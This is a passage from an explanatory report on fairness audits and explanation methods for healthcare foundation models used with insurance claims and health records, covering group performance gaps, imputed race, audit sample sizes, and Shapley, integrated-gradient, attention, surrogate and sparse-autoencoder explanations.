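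To measure fairness, the team compared the AUC in each group with the AUC for everyone else and recorded the largest difference. They grouped patients by sex, by race, and by healthcare use, which they split into thirds by days of care per year. For each task, they ranked the seven models from the smallest gap to the largest, then averaged the ranks. The table shows the Columbia results.

| Model | Average fairness rank | Average gap in AUC | Average AUC |
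|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 3.20 | 6 points | 79% |
| Mamba | 3.32 | 5 points | 75% |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.71 | 7 points | 76% |
| Llama | 3.80 | 7 points | 75% |
| CEHR-BERT | 3.90 | 9 points | 73% |
| CORE-BEHRT | 3.95 | 8 points | 68% |
| Best conventional model | 6.12 | 14 points | 76% |

The Boston results were similar, with an average rank of 3.08 for MOTOR and 6.33 for the best conventional model. This is good evidence that pretraining can narrow performance gaps between patient groups in models that use coded health records.

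However, a rank does not show the size of a gap. The conventional model had the largest racial gap of the seven models on both readmission and pancreatic cancer, but the gap was only 2.2 points on readmission and 39 points on pancreatic cancer. Both results count equally toward its average rank. MOTOR has a good overall rank, but it came fourth on pancreatic cancer with a racial gap of 23 points.

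MOTOR also narrowed the performance gap between patients with different levels of healthcare use, which is particularly relevant to insurers. The gap fell from 26 points with the conventional model to 8 with MOTOR for heart attacks, and from 23 to 16 for type 2 diabetes. But these figures, like ReClaim's disease results, count only diagnosed disease.

The benchmark included no spending forecasts, and because AUC measures only ranking, equal AUCs would not rule out a payment gap.

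### What the weaker results mean for a buyer

With only a small set of labeled patients, MOTOR ranked patients better than the best conventional model, with an AUC of 69% against 63%. However, its probabilities were less accurate. Its average calibration error, the typical difference between the predicted risk and the share of patients who had the outcome, was 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for the conventional model. With up to 100,000 labeled patients, both models had an error of about 1 point.

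If a payer buys such a model and it predicts that 1,500 of 10,000 members will be hospitalized, the true number could be 700 or 2,300 if the 8-point errors all ran in the same direction. The payer could still use the ranking to choose which members a nurse should call, but it should recalibrate the probabilities on its own claims before using them to set premiums. Insurers usually have plenty of spending data for this, but a researcher with a few hundred cases confirmed by chart review is more likely to have trouble recalibrating.

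The foundation models also did poorly on some rare conditions. For chronic lymphocytic leukemia, the best of them reached an AUC of 65%, compared with 72% for the best conventional model. For stroke they did no better than conventional models (87.6% compared with 88.2%), and fine-tuning two of the models didn't help. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not capture events that affect fewer than 1% of patients.

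Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Celiac disease appears to be about as rare as the leukemia in these data, yet MOTOR reached 79% on it and the best conventional model only 58%. ReClaim's gains over LightGBM were largest on rare diseases, perhaps because Ma and colleagues pretrained it on about 30 times as many patients. A payer worried about a few very expensive diseases should test a model on each one separately, and a researcher studying a rare cancer should keep a conventional model for comparison.

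The transfer test is the strongest reason for caution about buying a model trained elsewhere. Jeanselme and colleagues took a version of Mamba pretrained at Stanford, ran it on Columbia's records and fitted the final logistic regression to Columbia patients. It consistently did worse than the same type of model pretrained at Columbia, and worse than the conventional models. The two sets of records differ a lot. Columbia's patients averaged 118 days a year with a recorded event, compared with 29 in the Stanford data.

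That test covered only one model and one pair of hospitals, and the published results do not show whether the gaps between groups widened. ReClaim, which was trained on claims, lost less performance on hospital records. Its average AUC was 2.8 points lower on Stanford data and 5.9 points lower on Yale data than in its claims test. It still scored above the LightGBM models, but those were also trained on claims, so the test did not compare ReClaim with a model built locally. The team could not test spending forecasts on the hospital records, which contained no payments, and warns that these forecasts may not transfer to payers with different payment rules.

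A payer should therefore compare a purchased model with a conventional one fitted to its own members, separately for each patient group. A large insurer could also pretrain its own foundation model. Pretraining each model at Columbia took 0.7 to 3 days on one server with four high-end graphics processors.

### Heart tracings and chest X-rays

In *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, Patel, An and Chen (2026) tested whether pretraining narrows racial gaps in predicting heart failure from electrocardiograms. They used recordings from 187,694 patients with high blood pressure or a past heart attack, 20,029 of whom later developed heart failure. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to AUC but accounts for when patients develop the disease.

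| Model | C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small conventional network | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Foundation model, pretrained | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same architecture, no pretraining | 0.789 | 0.055 |

The last two rows suggest that pretraining, not the architecture, narrowed the gap. But the team froze the pretrained model and trained the other from scratch, so the training method may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. Asian patients made up only 3% of the sample, or about 400 cases of heart failure.

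The chest X-ray evidence is less favorable. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (*Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, 2025) used 243,331 images to train classifiers that recognize X-rays with no abnormal finding. A false positive here is a patient with an abnormality whom the model clears. The false-positive rates for Black and White patients differed by 7.1 percentage points with a conventional network (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 8.8), and by 8.5 and 6.6 points with two medical foundation models.

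Better labels narrowed the racial gaps more than pretraining did. The gaps for these three models shrank by 18% to 24% when the team replaced labels from a rule-based program with labels that a language model had extracted from the radiologists' reports. Errors in the labels used to score the models may have caused some of the original gap.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The C-index measures ranking, while a false-positive rate also depends on the cutoff and on how common the condition is in each group.

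We can't infer much about insurance claims from either result. An electrocardiogram measures the heart's electrical activity directly, so once someone has the test, the recording doesn't depend on whether they could afford three earlier visits to a specialist. In claims, a missing visit changes both the model's input and the outcome it predicts. Ana and Beth, the two equally ill women with different access to care, might have similar electrocardiograms but would have very different claims. More pretraining on claims could therefore make a model better at predicting that Beth will continue to get little care.

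This problem also affects images, since access affects who gets a test, and *FairLLaVA* cites evidence that software can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. But the studies do not address the main difficulties of forecasting spending, which are negotiated prices, a few huge bills, and a target that measures care rather than illness. The Columbia benchmark is closer to claims data because it used coded records of visits, diagnoses and drugs.

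### When a weak model looks fair

In the heart failure study, the small conventional network was more accurate than the pretrained model for White, Black and Asian patients. Its racial gap was larger because its advantage was bigger for some groups than for others. A hospital that chose the model with the smaller gap would get less accurate predictions for all three groups.

The same problem appears in the Columbia results. CORE-BEHRT had the lowest average AUC of any model but a much better fairness rank than the conventional model. For type 2 diabetes, it had the smallest gap between men and women, at 1.2 points, and the lowest AUC, at 68%. MOTOR's gap was 1.6 points and its AUC was 81%. A model that gave everyone a random score would have almost no gap, because its AUC would be about 50% in every group.

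*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) gives an example from a conventional model. Its AUC was between 68% and 69% in every racial group, and the share of readmissions it missed differed by at most 3.4 percentage points between groups. The developers concluded that the model needed no correction. But it missed 37% to 41% of readmissions, depending on the group, and over 70% of the patients it flagged were not readmitted.

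*FairLLaVA* addresses this problem with a score that divides overall performance M by one plus the gap between the best- and worst-served groups:

M / (1 + gap)

The Columbia averages give MOTOR a score of 0.75, the best conventional model 0.67 and CORE-BEHRT 0.63, which seems a reasonable order. But the heart failure results give the pretrained model a higher score than the small network, 0.769 against 0.762, even though the small network was better for every group. Because a single score can rank a worse model higher, it is safer to publish the performance for each group and to reject any model that does worse for every group than an available alternative.

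### Missing and imputed race

At Columbia, race was missing for 61.7% of patients and ethnicity for 75.1%, so the racial gaps cover only the minority of patients whose race was recorded. If these patients visit the hospital more often, their outcomes may also be easier to predict.

Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied when staff first entered each patient's race in the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 primary care practices. Delays were common and varied by race. Leaving out patients whose race had not yet been recorded often changed a practice's estimates of how common a condition was in a racial group by 10 percentage points or more. An insurer that audits a model soon after launch could therefore get a different result a year later even if the model had not changed.

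Analysts often fill the gaps with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are White and 30% are Black, and that a neighborhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 7 in every 100,000 Black Americans. The probability that someone with that surname who lives there is Black is 0.3 × 7 / (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false because relatives live near each other. A newer version also uses first names.

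Many audits then assign each person to a single group and treat the result as fact. Suppose a model underpays for Black members by $1,000 each and is accurate on average for White members. The insurer's software assigns race as follows:

| | Labeled Black | Labeled White |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Black members | 700 | 300 |
| 9,000 White members | 300 | 8,700 |

The labels are right for 94% of members. But only 700 of the 1,000 people labeled Black are Black, so the average underpayment is $700 in that group and $33 in the group labeled White. The gap measured in the audit is therefore $667, a third less than the true gap of $1,000.

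Labeling errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to spending. Suppose the 700 correctly labeled Black members live in mostly Black neighborhoods with few clinics, and the model underpays for them by $1,600 each. The 300 mislabeled Black members live elsewhere, and the model overpays for them by $400 each. The true average is still an underpayment of $1,000, but if the model is accurate for the White members in both columns, the audit finds a gap of about $1,133. Using voter records that included self-reported race, Xin and colleagues found that proxy race could shrink or enlarge estimated gaps in North Carolina car insurance premiums.

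Better statistical methods can help. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes one called BIRDiE, which uses each person's probabilities of belonging to different racial groups instead of assigning them to one. Its estimates are unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Spending may not meet the second condition. For example, surnames can distinguish people of Vietnamese and Indian descent, who may use care differently even though both groups count as Asian. Gosciak and colleagues found that imputing race did not reliably correct the errors caused by delays.

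Where possible, asking members their race is better than imputing it. An insurer could survey a random sample of members and use their answers to check the imputed labels. MarketScan users can neither survey enrollees nor impute their race.

Disability data have a similar problem. In *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Mathews, Martino and colleagues (2026) note that Medicare's only disability measure for all beneficiaries identifies people who qualified before age 65 because they couldn't work, so it omits anyone whose limitations began later. They built a model that predicts limitations from claims, but an audit that used it would have to allow for its errors too, especially among people who get little care.

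### An audit for a spending model

An insurer that wants to replace its payment formula with forecasts from a foundation model should test both on the same members, with a year of claims that was not used to develop either one. The members should come from the population the insurer will pay for.

An audit should compare a model's performance by age, sex, race, major diagnosis, type of insurance and neighborhood income. *KAISEN* (2026) warns that an audit limited to race and sex misses disparities linked to income, housing and access to care, and *RISED* (2026) includes insurance type because it reflects differences in access. For a claims model, it also helps to include people with short enrollment and people with few visits in the past year. Checking a few combinations, such as Black members with a mental health diagnosis, can reveal gaps that don't show up in broader groups. The insurer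 should choose the groups before seeing any results, because some gaps can appear by chance. If 20 groups had no true gaps and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

The main measures are net compensation and the predictive ratio for each group. The auditor should also break them down by type of bill and by level of forecast cost, because errors can cancel out. Flonner found that a model could forecast total spending reasonably well even when it was less accurate for one costly type of care. If the insurer also flags high-cost members, the auditor should measure recall and calibration within each group. If the insurer will use the forecasts to decide who gets extra care, the auditor should repeat the tests against a measure of illness.

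The difference in a group's net compensation between two models equals the difference between their average forecasts for that group, because actual spending cancels out. Before the year begins, the insurer can therefore see which groups would gain or lose from switching models, using a much smaller sample than other comparisons require. It needs the actual spending to learn which model is more accurate.

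**Sample sizes.** A 95% confidence interval for net compensation extends about 1.96 × σ / √n on either side of the estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors and n is the number of people in the group. The table uses the spread of spending in the Medicare sample from earlier sections. The last column assumes the model explains 37% of the variation, as ReClaim did in its first test.

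| Margin on either side | People needed, forecasting the average for everyone | People needed, R-squared of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,300 | 800 |
| $500 | 5,300 | 3,300 |
| $200 | 33,000 | 21,000 |
| $100 | 133,000 | 84,000 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. Groups whose costs vary widely, such as people with cancer, need more people than the table shows.

Another reason that testing flags requires large groups is that few members have high costs. If recall is 36%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 high-cost members. In the ReClaim study population, 4.4% of members had high costs, so each group would need about 8,000 members.

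The auditor can calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each. The auditor should sample people rather than records, because one person's claims from different years are related. Jeanselme and colleagues resampled records and acknowledge that this may understate the uncertainty for new patients.

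The insurer should also decide in advance how large a gap it will accept. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) did this for their own company's software, using 7,166 cases that people had reviewed. They set a limit of 5 percentage points on differences in error rates and checked whether the whole confidence interval fell within it, which it did for most groups. For race, the estimated differences were small but the intervals were too wide, so they called the result inconclusive.

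That rule is better than passing a model because it shows no statistically significant gap, since a small enough sample will rarely show one. But it requires large groups. To compare recall between two groups with a margin of error of 2.5 points, which would leave some room inside a 5-point limit, an insurer would need about 64,000 members in each. For a group of 400 members, the margin of error on net compensation would be roughly $1,400 even with the better model. The insurer could combine its data with other insurers' to test a group that small, and should report the result as unknown until then.

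## Methods for explaining a foundation model's prediction

An audit may show that a model's forecasts are $1,000 too low for a group of members without showing which parts of their histories lead to the low forecasts. Identifying those parts requires an explanation method, and the best one depends on who is asking.

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment wants to know which fact counted against them, whether it is true, and what evidence would change the decision. The law may entitle them to a reason. The insurer's reviewing clinician has to judge whether the basis for the software's output applies to this patient. An actuary mainly wants to know what drives the total cost for 10,000 members, and whether the forecast will still hold after a hospital raises its prices. An auditor looks for inputs that act as proxies for race or poor access to care. A scientist who matches patients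 by their embeddings needs to know whether those embeddings reflect how ill people were before treatment.

An explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Most doctors would find it plausible that diabetes raised a spending forecast, even if the model had relied mainly on the patient's type of insurance plan.

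### Shapley values

Shapley values are a form of feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together.

Suppose a model forecasts $5,000 for a person whose record contains neither a diabetes code nor an insulin prescription. The forecast is $9,000 with the diabetes code alone, $8,000 with the insulin prescription alone, and $10,000 with both. The method adds these entries in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the forecast.

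| Order | Added by diabetes | Added by insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes first | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Insulin first | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Average | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The averages add up to $5,000, which is the whole difference between this person's forecast and the baseline. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the general formula for code i among M codes:

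φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of codes other than i, |S| is the number of codes in S, and f(S) is the forecast when the record contains only those codes. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the codes in S come before code i.

The split in the example depends heavily on the $8,000 forecast for someone who takes insulin but has no diabetes. Such people are very rare, so the training data contain few of them and the forecast is close to a guess. An analyst can also calculate it in two reasonable ways. Deleting the diabetes code and running the model on what remains gives $8,000. Averaging the forecasts for real people who take insulin might give $10,000, because nearly all of them have diabetes. The split would then assign $2,000 to diabetes and $3,000 to insulin, the reverse of the first result. Reporting $5,000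 for diabetes and its treatment together is safer. Neither split shows what would happen to the person's bills if they stopped taking insulin.

The number of sets doubles with each added code, so twenty codes require about a million forecasts. Histories in the ReClaim data average 517 tokens, according to Ma and colleagues. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets.

ReClaim's spending forecasts would be harder still to explain, because each one is an average of 20 random simulations. If annual spending across one person's simulations had a standard deviation of $10,000, the difference between two such forecasts would have a standard error of about $3,200. A $2,000 contribution from insulin would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Reducing the standard error to $200 would take about 5,000 simulated years for each version of the history. A developer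 could avoid this by fitting a formula that predicts annual spending directly from the embedding, but the explanation would then apply to that formula and not to the simulated forecast.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution that doesn't require testing sets of codes. Inside the network, each token is a list of numbers, so software can fade a whole history in gradually, from a baseline of zeros to the actual values. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the forecast changes as each input changes. It then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies by the total change in the input:

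IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, F is the forecast, and α runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end.

The diabetes example shows the calculation. Let d and n rise from 0 to 1 as the diabetes and insulin codes fade in. This function matches all four forecasts:

F = 5,000 + 4,000d + 3,000n − 2,000dn

When both codes are at α, the gradient is 4,000 − 2,000α for diabetes and 3,000 − 2,000α for insulin. Averaged over α from 0 to 1, the gradients are $3,000 and $2,000, the same split as before. In a real network the two methods usually disagree, partly because the path passes through inputs with partially present codes, which never occur in training.

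In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) applied this method to BERT-LER, a model they pretrained on about half of a data set covering 75 million patients. They preferred the method to Shapley values because the number of calculations depends on how many steps the path has, not on the length of the patient's history. For predictions that a patient's asthma would worsen, the highest attributions went to codes for asthma severity, frequent use of rescue inhalers, chronic lung disease and obesity. The explanations are plausible because these are known risk factors.

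Albuterol, a common inhaler drug, appears in the study under several codes, each with its own attribution. Du and colleagues advise reading these attributions together, since a drug that accounts for a large part of a prediction can look minor when its share is spread over six lines of the list. ReClaim has less of this problem with drugs because it records them by active ingredient, but it splits the code for type 2 diabetes into two tokens.

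Laboratory tests are harder to interpret. Doctors order a test for a reason, so the order carries information about where a patient was treated and how ill they seemed. When Du and colleagues removed the test results but kept the record that each test took place, the AUC for predicting loss of asthma control fell only from 68.2% to 67.6%. For predicting anemia results, where the values matter more, it fell from 91.0% to 78.7%. Insurance claims lack test results, so if a claims model gives a kidney test a high attribution, that can only be because someone ordered the test.

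### Attention weights

A Transformer builds its summary of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions set by attention weights. An earlier health-record model called RETAIN used attention weights to explain its predictions, with one set for visits and another for the items within each visit. *T-MoXAI* (2026) notes that later research has questioned whether attention weights faithfully represent a model's reasoning. If the final summary takes 30% of its mix from a hospital stay and 1% from a flu shot, the hospital stay may not have mattered 30 times as much.

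An attention weight shows how much of a token's information a layer used, but not whether that information raised or lowered the prediction. Later layers can also amplify or cancel the information. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, also reports that it is difficult to extract pure measures of relevance from attention weights, and describes methods that combine the weights with other forms of attribution. One of these, Chefer's method, multiplies the weights by gradients so that attention counts only where it affects the output.

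### Simple surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs and examined in its place. LIME, the best-known version, explains one prediction at a time. It deletes random combinations of codes from a person's history, runs the original model on each edited history, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to histories close to the real one. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. They can mislead if the original model's predictions don't vary linearly near that person's history, or if many of the edited histories are unrealistic.

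In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for the whole of CLMBR, a foundation model with 141 million weights that Stanford researchers trained on 2.57 million patients' records. They trained a small Transformer to reproduce CLMBR's predictions of long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care, using about 5,000 cases for each outcome, and then calculated Shapley values for this surrogate.

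Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the surrogate is not the close approximation of CLMBR they describe. Judging by the share of positive cases in the test data, the published scores measure agreement with CLMBR's flags. For long stays, the surrogate missed 40% of the patients CLMBR had flagged, and 59% of the patients it did flag had not been flagged by CLMBR. For transfers to intensive care, it flagged only a quarter of the patients CLMBR had flagged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two models. Even perfect Shapley values for this surrogate would therefore do little to explain why CLMBR flagged a particular patient.

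### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a history that would change the result. If a model flags everyone with a forecast above a cutoff c, the software looks for an edited history x′ that is as close as possible to the real history x:

minimize distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ c

A counterfactual explanation is often the most useful kind for a patient contesting a denial. If a patient is told, "The software would have approved the operation if the record had shown six weeks of physical therapy," they can check whether the record is incomplete. They may have had the therapy at a clinic that never sent its notes.

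For spending forecasts, the edits need to make medical sense. Deleting a diabetes code but leaving years of insulin and eye exams produces an odd history, and the forecast for it may be meaningless. Several edits can also be equally small, and the software may show only one.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model, not the effect of treatment. Removing a semaglutide prescription from a man's record might lower his predicted costs because people who take the drug tend to have expensive care, but taking him off the drug could make him sicker and raise his bills. Waxler and colleagues therefore leave questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work on Epic's model.

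### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

Attributions are hard to interpret when a model's inputs are embeddings, because the individual numbers have no labels. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting Shapley values only for each type of data. Their model used vital signs, X-rays and radiology notes from intensive care patients. Vital signs contributed most. Images contributed little across all patients but much more among those with no missing data, so the ranking partly reflected which records the hospital had.

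Concept-based methods work at a level between single codes and whole types of data. The analyst picks a concept such as kidney disease, collects histories with and without it, and finds the direction in the embedding that best separates the two groups. The next step is to move one patient's embedding h a small distance ε along that direction v and see how much the forecast changes:

sensitivity = [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε

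An auditor who has self-reported race for some members could use the same approach to check whether embeddings contain information about race. Finding such information doesn't prove that the forecast depends on it. The direction for kidney disease may also reflect age and specialist visits, because people with the disease are older than average and see more specialists.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list:

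h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in this patient, and b is a constant. For any one patient, nearly all the z values are zero. People look at the histories in which a feature is strongest and try to name it.

If the forecast is a linear formula with weights w on the embedding, each feature contributes roughly z × (w·d) dollars. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) used this algebra to break down a score that identifies people with treatment-resistant depression. The underlying model was a small Transformer trained on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the paper catalogued 7,712 of the model's features.

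A feature can seem to represent a diagnosis when it responds to something that often occurs with that diagnosis. Suppose a feature responds to the code for acid reflux, and 40% of its activity occurs in people with gastritis, compared with 8% of all participants. If 35% of everyone with reflux also has gastritis, reflux leaves only 5 percentage points unexplained. Antal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for age, timing and other diagnoses. They found that some features reflected how staff recorded a diagnosis rather than the patient's health, which an auditor would want to know.

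The features also depend on chance. When the team trained the autoencoder three times on the same model, 53% of the features appeared in at least two runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports that only 21% of features recurred across three runs, though it used a different matching rule. Its model, FlatASCEND, has 14.5 million weights, about a tenth as many as the smallest ReClaim. One of the model's features made clinical sense, combining the sedatives and opioids typical of patients on a ventilator, but Sainsbury and colleagues warn against treating individual features as stable.

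Sainsbury and colleagues also measured how much predictive information the rewriting loses. Using the first 48 hours of intensive care records, a formula fitted to the features predicted death with an AUC of 83.6%, compared with 91.4% for the original embeddings and 86.4% for simple counts of events. For length of stay in another data set, R-squared fell from 0.67 with the embeddings to 0.13 with the features. Spending forecasts also predict an amount, so an explanation built from these features might leave out most of what the forecast depends on. When the team changed individual features to see whether the model's output changed as expected, the effects were not statistically significant.

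### Simulated histories

Waxler and colleagues argue that models like theirs provide "a unique form of interpretability" because clinicians and researchers can read the simulated futures and study the events that lead to an outcome. The claim has some merit because ReClaim's spending forecast is the average of its simulated bills, so a reader can divide it exactly into future costs, such as hospital stays and prescriptions. Shapley values and integrated gradients also add up exactly, but they divide the forecast's difference from a baseline among items in the patient's past record.

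Suppose that 17 of the 20 simulated years for the man with diabetes from the first section contain only clinic visits and drugs and cost $4,000 each. The other three include a hospital stay and cost $40,000 each. His forecast is $9,400, of which $6,000 comes from the three years with a hospital stay. An actuary can see from this that he will probably cost well under $9,400 but has a small chance of costing far more, which matters a great deal for stop-loss insurance. A doctor can also check whether the simulated hospital stays make medical sense.

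The simulations show what might happen, but not why the model assigns an outcome its probability. The model might base the man's chance of a hospital stay on his diabetes, his stay in April 2022, or the usual practices of Connecticut hospitals, and the 20 simulated futures could look the same in each case. If the model simulates few specialist visits for Beth, who lives three hours from a kidney specialist, an analyst can't tell from the futures whether it treated her as healthy or as unable to get care. To find out, the analyst has to change the history and rerun the model, or use an attribution method.

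Within one simulated year, earlier events influence later ones. For example, a simulated infection may raise the probability of a later hospital stay. This doesn't establish that infections cause hospital stays, because the model learned from the order in which events usually appear in records.

Twenty simulations are also too few to estimate the probability of a rare event precisely. If 3 of 20 simulated years include a hospital stay, the 95% confidence interval for the model's own probability runs from about 3% to 38%. Waxler and colleagues found that predictions improved steadily with more simulations and began to level off at around 64, though rare diseases seemed to need more. A reader who sees only one or two vivid simulated futures could misunderstand what the model predicts.

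After its second training stage, ReClaim predicts disease risks directly from a single pass over the patient's history, which is faster but produces no simulated history to inspect.

### Maps of disease codes

Ma and colleagues publish a map of ReClaim's embeddings for diagnosis codes. Software reduces each code's embedding, a long list of numbers, to two coordinates and plots it as a dot. Heart conditions appear near one another, and metabolic diseases appear close to cardiovascular ones. This is reasonable evidence that pretraining organized the codes in a medically sensible way.

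The map does not explain any person's forecast because it shows codes, not patients. Everyone with type 2 diabetes shares the same dot, whether their forecast is $3,000 or $60,000. The map also shows the codes before the network combines them with a person's age, drugs, payments and gaps in care, and that step produces most of the differences between forecasts. Even a map of patients would show only which patients resemble each other, not what the resemblance is based on.

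### Testing faithfulness

The usual test deletes inputs. If an explanation ranks certain codes highest, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those codes should change it very little. Researchers call the two measurements comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = f(all codes) − f(all except the top codes)

sufficiency = f(all codes) − f(top codes only)

An explanation is faithful if deleting the features it ranks highest changes the prediction a lot (high comprehensiveness) and keeping only those features changes it little (low sufficiency). In the insulin example, deleting diabetes lowers the forecast by $2,000 and deleting insulin lowers it by $1,000, so the Shapley ranking passes the deletion test.

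Fan and colleagues ran this test on diagnosis codes and laboratory events from a Boston hospital. They trained three types of neural network to predict death, length of stay and a serious complication of diabetes, and explained about 1,000 cases for each of the nine combinations of network and outcome. The table shows in how many combinations each method scored better than choosing inputs at random, and in how many it scored better than integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and GIM are other methods based on how changes pass through the network.

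| Method | Beat random choice | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer (attention × gradients) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

An insurer has little reason to use LIME on records like these if random choice does better a third of the time. LIME is also slower than some other methods. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with Shapley values and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The Chefer method works only on models with attention, but these include ReClaim and Epic's model.

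These were conventional models, each trained for one task, and the ranking might differ for a foundation model. Fan and colleagues note that large Transformers can compensate when part of their input is removed, which hides how much that part mattered. Correlated codes cause a similar problem. If a model can infer diabetes from insulin, deleting the diabetes code may barely change the forecast, even though the forecast depends on the person having diabetes.

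Deletion also creates histories that no patient has. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effect of changing the input and if the changes are of a kind included in training. Deleting diabetes but keeping insulin fails the second condition. The developer of a claims model could meet it by hiding random groups of related codes during training, so that the training data includes incomplete histories.

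Another test replaces the trained weights with random numbers and repeats the explanation. The random network has learned nothing about medicine, so its explanations should look very different. If they don't, the method is describing the input rather than the model. This would be a useful check on *X-FEMR*, where the codes that most often counted as important were heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Nurses record vital signs frequently, so a method that favored common codes could produce a similar result. Huang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model relies on clinically meaningful events, and report that 27% to 31% of the important events matched a list of validated predictors.

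An explanation's stability is the easiest property to check. Epic's data include the day of a diagnosis but not the time, so Waxler and colleagues put diagnoses from the same day in random order. An auditor could shuffle them again and rerun the explanation. If the top reason changes from heart failure to back pain, neither reason is reliable enough to send to a patient. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, since a method that named age as the main reason for every forecast would also pass this test.

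Such tests are still uncommon for models of coded health records. Huang and colleagues describe explanation methods for these models as "largely unexplored" and call theirs the first to work at the level of single tokens. Du and colleagues, however, cite two earlier studies that applied gradient methods to smaller groups of patients. None of the tests described here examined a spending forecast from insurance claims.

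### Explanations that fail some groups

An explanation method can be less faithful for one group than another even if the model is equally accurate for both. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models. Much of the data consisted of pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she." It measured how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were, and every method showed significant gender gaps in some of the tests. The gaps persisted in models trained only on balanced data, so the paper attributes them mainly to the explanation methods.

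These were short English sentences, and the gaps may be much larger or smaller in medical records. Dhaini and colleagues also cite three earlier studies of tabular data, which is closer to the format of claims, but those studies used only linear models and small neural networks. An insurer can check its own system by running the deletion test separately for each group in its fairness audit.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can hide the effect of missing care on a claims model's prediction, because they give zero credit to anything absent from both the person's record and the baseline. Suppose Beth and Ana are equally ill, but Beth's earlier claims contain only family doctor visits and refills, while Ana's include years of specialist care. Beth's forecast is low mostly because of care she didn't get. An explanation that uses an empty history as the baseline would list her visits and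 refills but omit the missing specialist care, so the person with worse access to care would get the less informative explanation. ReClaim's tokens for months without events could receive some of the credit, but they don't show what kind of care was missing. Using Ana's history as the baseline would reveal the difference, but someone must first identify an equally ill patient who gets proper care.

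### Manipulated explanations and reviewers' errors

An insurer can also change the explanation without changing the model by choosing a different baseline. In the first example, diabetes accounts for $3,000 of the forecast. If the insurer compares the person with others who have diabetes, using the $9,000 forecast as the baseline, diabetes disappears from the explanation and insulin accounts for the remaining $1,000. Both calculations are correct, so an insurer that wanted to avoid naming a sensitive condition could choose the second.

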